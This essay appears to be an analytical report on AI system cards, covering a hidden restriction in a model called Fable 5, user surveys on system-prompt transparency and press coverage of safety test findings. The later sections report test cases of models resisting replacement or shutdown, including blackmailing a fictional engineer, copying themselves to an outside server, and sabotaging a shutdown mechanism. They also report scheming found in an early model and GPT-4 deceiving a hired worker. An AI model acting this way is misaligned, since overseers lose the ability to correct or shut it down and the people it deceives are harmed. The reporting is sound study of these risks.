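Much safety research involves training models or studying their internal workings, so a classifier can mistake it for frontier development. The forum post's author spoke to many friends in the field during the first day. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the restriction, and this made them very hesitant to use Fable. They were a small group reacting to fresh news, but their hesitation shows that a hidden restriction can deter researchers whose requests it would not affect.

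Critics also worried that the restriction would distort academic tests of the model. A benchmark of AI research skills might have triggered it, and the tester would then have reported the weakened model's score as Fable's real ability. Since the reversal, testers can at least see when Opus has taken over.

The accusation that Anthropic was holding back its rivals is harder to settle. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The forum post made a related point about concentration of power. If the best models speed up AI development, a company that keeps that help for itself makes it harder for academics, open-source developers and other labs to catch up.

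Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he proposed that the lab with the top model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else could. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing. But it would stop only until a rival used the model to overtake its maker, and in the meantime more companies would get close to the frontier, which Anthropic said it feared. His objection is stronger than his proposal because Anthropic's staff did use Mythos 5 in their own work, so the restriction could slow other developers without slowing Anthropic.

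In his complaint, Neyshabur imagined Fable turning "a bit dumb" when someone asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic described the restriction as covering such a project only if it involved building a frontier language model. Fable's biology classifier would probably have interrupted the project first, in a way the user could see.

### Anthropic's case for the restriction

Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude could help other developers build systems as risky as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The card has some evidence that such help would be substantial. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 achieved an average speedup of about 70 times and Opus 4.8 about 33 times, while Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of human work. A rival limited to Opus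 would therefore lose much of this help but still have a substantial amount. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, so a persistent user might get a larger speedup than its average.

Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It had also judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz sees a tension between that judgement and the restriction, but the two are compatible, since a model can be useful to a rival long before it can do a researcher's whole job. However, Anthropic didn't explain how much help would justify the restriction.

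The restriction also matched the stated concern only loosely. If Anthropic was worried about developers with poor safeguards, it could have exempted those with good ones, but it didn't. A purely commercial policy would have looked much the same. Mowshowitz suspects mixed motives and thinks a company may legitimately stop customers from using its product to build a competing one. That defends the restriction as ordinary business but doesn't support Anthropic's claim that it was a safety measure.

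Anthropic's terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that technical enforcement would work on the people most willing to ignore the ban. That is reasonable, since a lawsuit is slow and a developer in another country may ignore it. But the terms are much broader than the restriction. According to the forum post, the consumer version bars customers from using Claude to develop competing products, including to train "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, that could cover Ready's travel app. Anthropic enforced only a small part of the ban, which supports its claim to have kept the scope narrow.

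After the protest, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also didn't want Claude to erode the lead that the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for example by improving chips that adversaries had developed. The original passage in the card lists chip design as an example but doesn't mention national security. Anthropic may have had this reason from the start, but it would have been more convincing if the company had given it before anyone complained.

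None of these arguments explains why the restriction had to be hidden. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what it blocks, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Mowshowitz thinks this was the real reason, and that hiding the restriction was the least disruptive choice if judged only by the answers people would get. He also reminds critics that Fable's users could always go back to Opus 4.8, which remained available on its old terms.

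The forum post's author noticed a weakness in this explanation. If hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat, Anthropic had more reason to hide the ones for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a failure could be much worse, but it made those visible and accepted the false positives. It also announced a visible version of the AI research restriction a day after the release, at the same price. Anthropic could therefore have launched with a cruder visible safeguard, and it chose the hidden one to spare users some interruptions. Lambert thought Anthropic should have waited, writing that a company shouldn't release a model if it can't meet its safety targets.

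Lambert would also have given academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. Anthropic does something similar for vetted biologists and security specialists, so the idea is practical. Such a programme would address the complaint about safety research, but Anthropic would still decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Lambert already objects that Anthropic trusts only itself with that kind of power.

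### How far the card held Anthropic to account

The protest began with a few sentences in Fable's system card. Critics could quote the policy word for word, so they didn't have to prove that the restriction existed. Anthropic changed the policy the next day without an order from a regulator or court. Goldman recalls a dispute from earlier in 2026, when Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, and developers complained that it had got worse. Those developers had to argue from their own experience of the tool.

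Several things made this restriction easy to notice and reverse. It affected experts with large audiences, some of whom read long system cards on the day of release, and Anthropic could replace the safeguard with a kind it already used. Anthropic had also filed confidentially that month to go public, giving it another reason to avoid a dispute with customers. A restriction that mainly affected people with less time and influence might have remained on page 13 unchallenged for much longer.

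The case also can't show how often developers restrict models without disclosing it anywhere. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. A company that never disclosed one would have faced no protest, because critics would have had no statement to quote. The disclosure rules in California's SB 53 might cover a safeguard like this one, but a developer can comply by publishing a document, without notifying the affected users.

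Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ and the explanation a B-, because he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for the error and how it happened. Ball was disappointed that it had happened at all but agreed that Anthropic had quickly done the right thing. Lambert thought the damage to users' trust would be permanent. Simula published its summary of the CAISS review after the reversal but still listed the covert safeguard and did not mention that Anthropic had dropped it.

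Anthropic gave the restriction less prominence in its next card for the same line of models. The restriction appears in the June card's section on novel safeguards, but the September card for Fable 5.1 has no such section. In that card's introduction, Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields, but not AI development. The restriction was still in force, since Anthropic was still reporting on its classifier's false positives that month. A researcher new to Fable in September was therefore more likely to learn of the restriction from an on-screen notice than from the card's opening pages.

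## What surveys and press coverage show about public reception

The people who protested against Fable 5's hidden restriction were mostly researchers and developers, so their anger is a poor guide to what other users want. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 chatbot users about system prompts and presented the results at a conference in April 2026.

### What chatbot users want to see

The team first sorted the contents of 1,309 system prompts into seven topics: the AI's role, its capabilities, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, its tools and setting, its values, and the quality of its answers. Most of the prompts (1,107) were for single-purpose chatbots, such as one that teaches German to beginners, and only 32 came from official sources.

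The participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had to be adults who were fluent in English and experienced with chatbots. They were from 19 countries, but more than half were from the UK or the US. Two-thirds had a university degree, and 44% used AI at least daily. Forty-three percent knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and only 12% had no idea.

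| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you want to see system prompts? | Yes 68%, depends on the situation 21%, no 11% |
| When? (several answers allowed) | At first use 60%, after an update 55%, in the settings 55% |
| Do you want influence over them? | Some form of influence 79%, none 13%, only to know how the prompt is designed 8% |
| What kind of influence? | Setting preferences 20%, choosing from preset options 15%, automatic adaptation 14%, unrestricted editing 8% |

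People who answered "depends" often wanted to see the prompt when the stakes were high, as with legal, medical or financial advice. Some wanted it when the AI refused an innocent request. Seventy-three per cent of all participants agreed that attackers could exploit published prompts, and 57% agreed that other users could misuse them.

In the settings menu, nearly half of participants chose the complete prompt, but at the start of a new chat a summary was more popular. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short "Prompt Quick Guide" with the full text still available, similar to the short standard summaries that other researchers want for system cards.

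Participants also rated how comfortable they were with each kind of instruction, from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable). On average, they were most comfortable with safety and legal rules (1.76) and least comfortable with instructions giving the AI a role or identity (2.39), though that rating is still on the comfortable side of the scale. Each person rated only three of the seven kinds, so each average comes from about 47 people.

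Participants cared most about privacy, which almost 80% called extremely important. Freedom from bias and human welfare came next. Participants saw reducing bias as the main benefit of system prompts and creating it as the main risk. The survey may have encouraged the worry about bias, because it illustrated instructions about values with xAI's line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

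Of the participants, 89% wanted at least some transparency. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, small enough to show that most people like them want it. But they were paid volunteers who had just spent much of a 40-minute survey thinking about system prompts, and saying yes required nothing of them. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not behaviour. Many people who want a prompt in the settings menu may never open it. Wanting to see a chatbot's instructions is also weak evidence of wanting to read 300 pages of test results.

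### Who reads the documents

Research on AI documentation has focused more on the documents than on their readers. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reviews many studies of what model cards contain, including an analysis of 256 cards, and some studies based on interviews and surveys. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) writes that model card users are often developers who need to know whether their own products will comply with laws and ethical guidelines.

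Some studies have tested whether a different format helps. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) surveyed 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people about a short card and a longer report on the risks and benefits of AI uses. Developers rated the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59, on a scale where 68 is usually considered average. People found the card quicker to understand, though some thought it too simple for complex decisions. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards helped users understand how a model behaves.

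These results support the case for a short summary, but they come from documents very different from a frontier system card. A usability score doesn't show whether reading a document changes anyone's trust in a model or decision to use it. Researchers could test that by giving a system card to one group but not another, then comparing which model each group chooses and how they use it.

### The blackmail test and its headlines

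Most people who hear about a system card probably do so through the news. In May 2025, a story from the Claude Opus 4 card spread unusually widely. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer was having an affair. Anthropic had also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

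The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied the values differed. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic had therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

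Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The 84% rate is compatible with this because it comes from one version of one scenario and doesn't measure how often a customer's use of the model would resemble that scenario.

Established news outlets mostly reported these conditions in their articles but not in their headlines. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, does not mention a test, but the article does. It also covers the forced choice, the model's preference for ethical means and Anthropic's conclusion that the findings were not a major new risk. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explains that the emails were fictional, and a Fortune news report (2025) calls the test "fictional and highly contrived". Any of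 these articles would have left readers reasonably well informed, but someone who saw only the headlines might have thought that Claude was blackmailing people.

Other sites left out more of the detail. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* applies the 84% to "self-preservation tests" in general. It also reports that Opus 4 blackmailed people far more often than earlier versions did. In its account of the test, Anthropic had written only that the rate was higher and that earlier models blackmailed in "a noticeable fraction" of runs. Fast Feed's headline, *This AI Is Starting to Blackmail Developers Who Try to Uninstall It*, implies that the targets were real developers, although the engineer in the test was fictional.

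The story also recirculated as if it were new. In February 2026, NDTV reported on a resurfaced video of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussing the company's shutdown research at a conference the year before. When asked whether Claude was ready to kill someone, she had said yes. A widely followed X account shared the clip as "BREAKING".

Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, argued that the sensational framing hid "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". The distinction is useful because a reader who pictures a scheming machine may not ask what the developer did wrong or how to fix it. But a flaw that leads an agent to threaten people could do harm whether or not the agent has anything like intentions.

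The attention to blackmail also made another finding in the card easy to miss. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had studied an early version of Opus 4 and found that it schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic blamed this largely on the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which the company had since reduced. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and relied on similar tests of its own to conclude that the problem was largely solved. Anyone judging whether Anthropic had tested the model adequately would have learned more from the lack of Apollo results on the final model than from the blackmail scenario.

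### When the card leaves out the context

Journalists can't report test conditions that the developer never published. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in a newspaper. In his version, GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

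The essay compared Harari's account with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. Researchers had told the model to hire someone on TaskRabbit, given it a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The model did invent the vision impairment. But Harari's account closely matched OpenAI's GPT-4 card, which left out the prompts and the human help. By contrast, Anthropic described the forced choice next to the blackmail result, so the BBC could include it. Even a careful critic with the transcripts can easily get such details wrong. Four days after publication, Quanta Magazine had to correct its own description of how people had guided GPT-4.

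Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told a London audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do". He later told Quanta Magazine that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in the Claude 4 card. The card describes a few cases of Opus 4 copying itself to an outside server, generally in fictional situations where it was about to undergo extremely harmful retraining. In the example Anthropic printed, the model gave an objection to weapons work as its reason. Hinton's retelling replaced that reason with a general wish to survive.

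Hinton defends his interpretation by arguing more broadly that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't behave this way. Someone sent to fetch a coffee doesn't accumulate resources so that nobody can stop them. The behaviour described in the card can't settle this disagreement, because testers set up the situation to provoke it.

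### The coverage of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a 303-page card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* quotes two claims from the card, that the model was Anthropic's "best-aligned" so far and that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both claims can be true, because a model that misbehaves less often may still be more dangerous if its misbehavior can do more damage.

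Much of the coverage was about the danger. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, complained that many people had taken Anthropic at its word and treated the release as a catastrophic event. That coverage left out Anthropic's reassuring assessment of the risk.

The model's critics mostly objected that Anthropic had published too little evidence. According to Claw Times, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Anthropic had not substantiated the model's capabilities. She called the announcement "a marketing post" and said its deliberately vague wording hid the evidence. The Guardian's Blake Montgomery, in *AI companies make powerful tech*, warned readers not to get carried away by the hype. Newport wanted people to disregard almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders can verify it.

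Newport's rule made sense when few outsiders could use the model, but his guess that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks now looks wrong. In Anthropic's June tests of cyber skills, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview but far better than Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6. Someone who follows Newport's rule would discount those tests too. But the UK AI Security Institute, not Anthropic, caught Mythos 5 attacking a real software project in July. Although that incident involved the successor model, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole line was hype.

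### Are alarming disclosures a form of marketing?

An essay in Quanta Magazine calls frightening stories in system cards "the best advertising money can't buy", arguing that people who hear that a chatbot schemes and lies come away impressed by its power. The Chinese technology site Leikeji argues that leading AI companies planned this publicity as a strategy. It compares safety reports to AnTuTu, a benchmark that phone makers use to show off their products, and suggests that AI companies now compete to publish the most dramatic risks. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and exploited workers.

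A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail test was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The employee wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about such risks (quoted in Willison, 2026). This supports the charge that Anthropic designed the test partly to persuade. But the remark is not evidence of a plan to sell Claude, because the employee's stated aim was to make policymakers take misalignment seriously, which could lead to rules that cost Anthropic money.

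The rest of the Opus 4 card fits the marketing theory less well. Anthropic reported that the model consistently failed when told to do harm subtly, that early versions readily took actions such as planning terrorist attacks when prompted, and that the company had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. These admissions don't help sell the model, because they make the company look careless or the model look clumsy. Quanta Magazine's argument that companies volunteer these documents was partly out of date by April 2026, since California's SB 53 had made some of the contents compulsory, though companies still choose how to present them.

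Almost any disclosure can look like a stunt to someone who already distrusts the company. People even suspected a stunt when they found OpenAI's rule against goblins. A better test is whether the developer gives enough detail for others to discount the alarming part. By that standard, the GPT-4 captcha story deserves more suspicion than the blackmail test, because OpenAI left out instructions that would have made the model look less impressive.

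The critics also want different things. If dramatic findings are advertising, journalists should give them less attention. But if Khlaaf and Bender are right that companies make vague claims of power without evidence, companies should publish more, including the prompts, the test conditions and the results that show a model's limits.

### Does the most open developer get the worst headlines?

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, argued the opposite in the week after the Opus 4 release. Anthropic had published 120 pages of safety findings and got headlines about scheming and blackmail. On social media, people attacked the company over the model's "ratting behavior", its tendency in some tests to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Goldman thought other companies would likely become less open to avoid similar treatment. She wanted more transparency,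 but with enough context for the public to understand the findings.

The first half of this argument is well supported. The early headlines were about Claude, although an Anthropic researcher said at the time that all frontier models did the same. As Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic then tested 16 models, including competitors', and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own. In June, Fortune (2025) covered the results for other companies' models too, but the coverage included those models only after someone had published tests of them.

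Good news drew similar headlines a year later. In May 2026, Anthropic traced the blackmail behaviour to stories about evil AI in Claude's training data and described a fix, which was to teach the model the reasons for behaving well as well as the rules (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*, 2026). GB News' headline, *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, again left out that the threat was part of a test, though the article reports that the latest models made no blackmail attempts. Companies can also face criticism for where they put a disclosure. In June, Fortune described the hidden restriction on Fable 5 as "buried" in the 319-page card.

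The evidence that bad headlines make other developers less open is much weaker. Goldman pointed to OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model, and to Google, which published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks late. Both events came before the blackmail headlines, so those headlines can't have caused them. The companies may have been reacting to earlier criticism, or may have been in a hurry.

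Not disclosing a problem also doesn't reliably protect a company from bad publicity. Days after the Opus 4 launch, the research firm Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI got the bad publicity without any credit for disclosing the problem.

Anthropic does not seem to have been discouraged. Its cards grew from 120 pages for Opus 4 to 303 for Mythos Preview and 319 for Fable 5. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform products, had told Goldman before the launch that Anthropic wanted to put "pressure on all the labs" to improve safety. Some of what competitors later published is consistent with that aim. In autumn 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Google described its own training mistake. But new laws took effect in the same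 period, the models became more dangerous, and outside testers found more problems, so it is impossible to tell how much Anthropic's example contributed. Outsiders also cannot count the findings that the companies chose not to publish.
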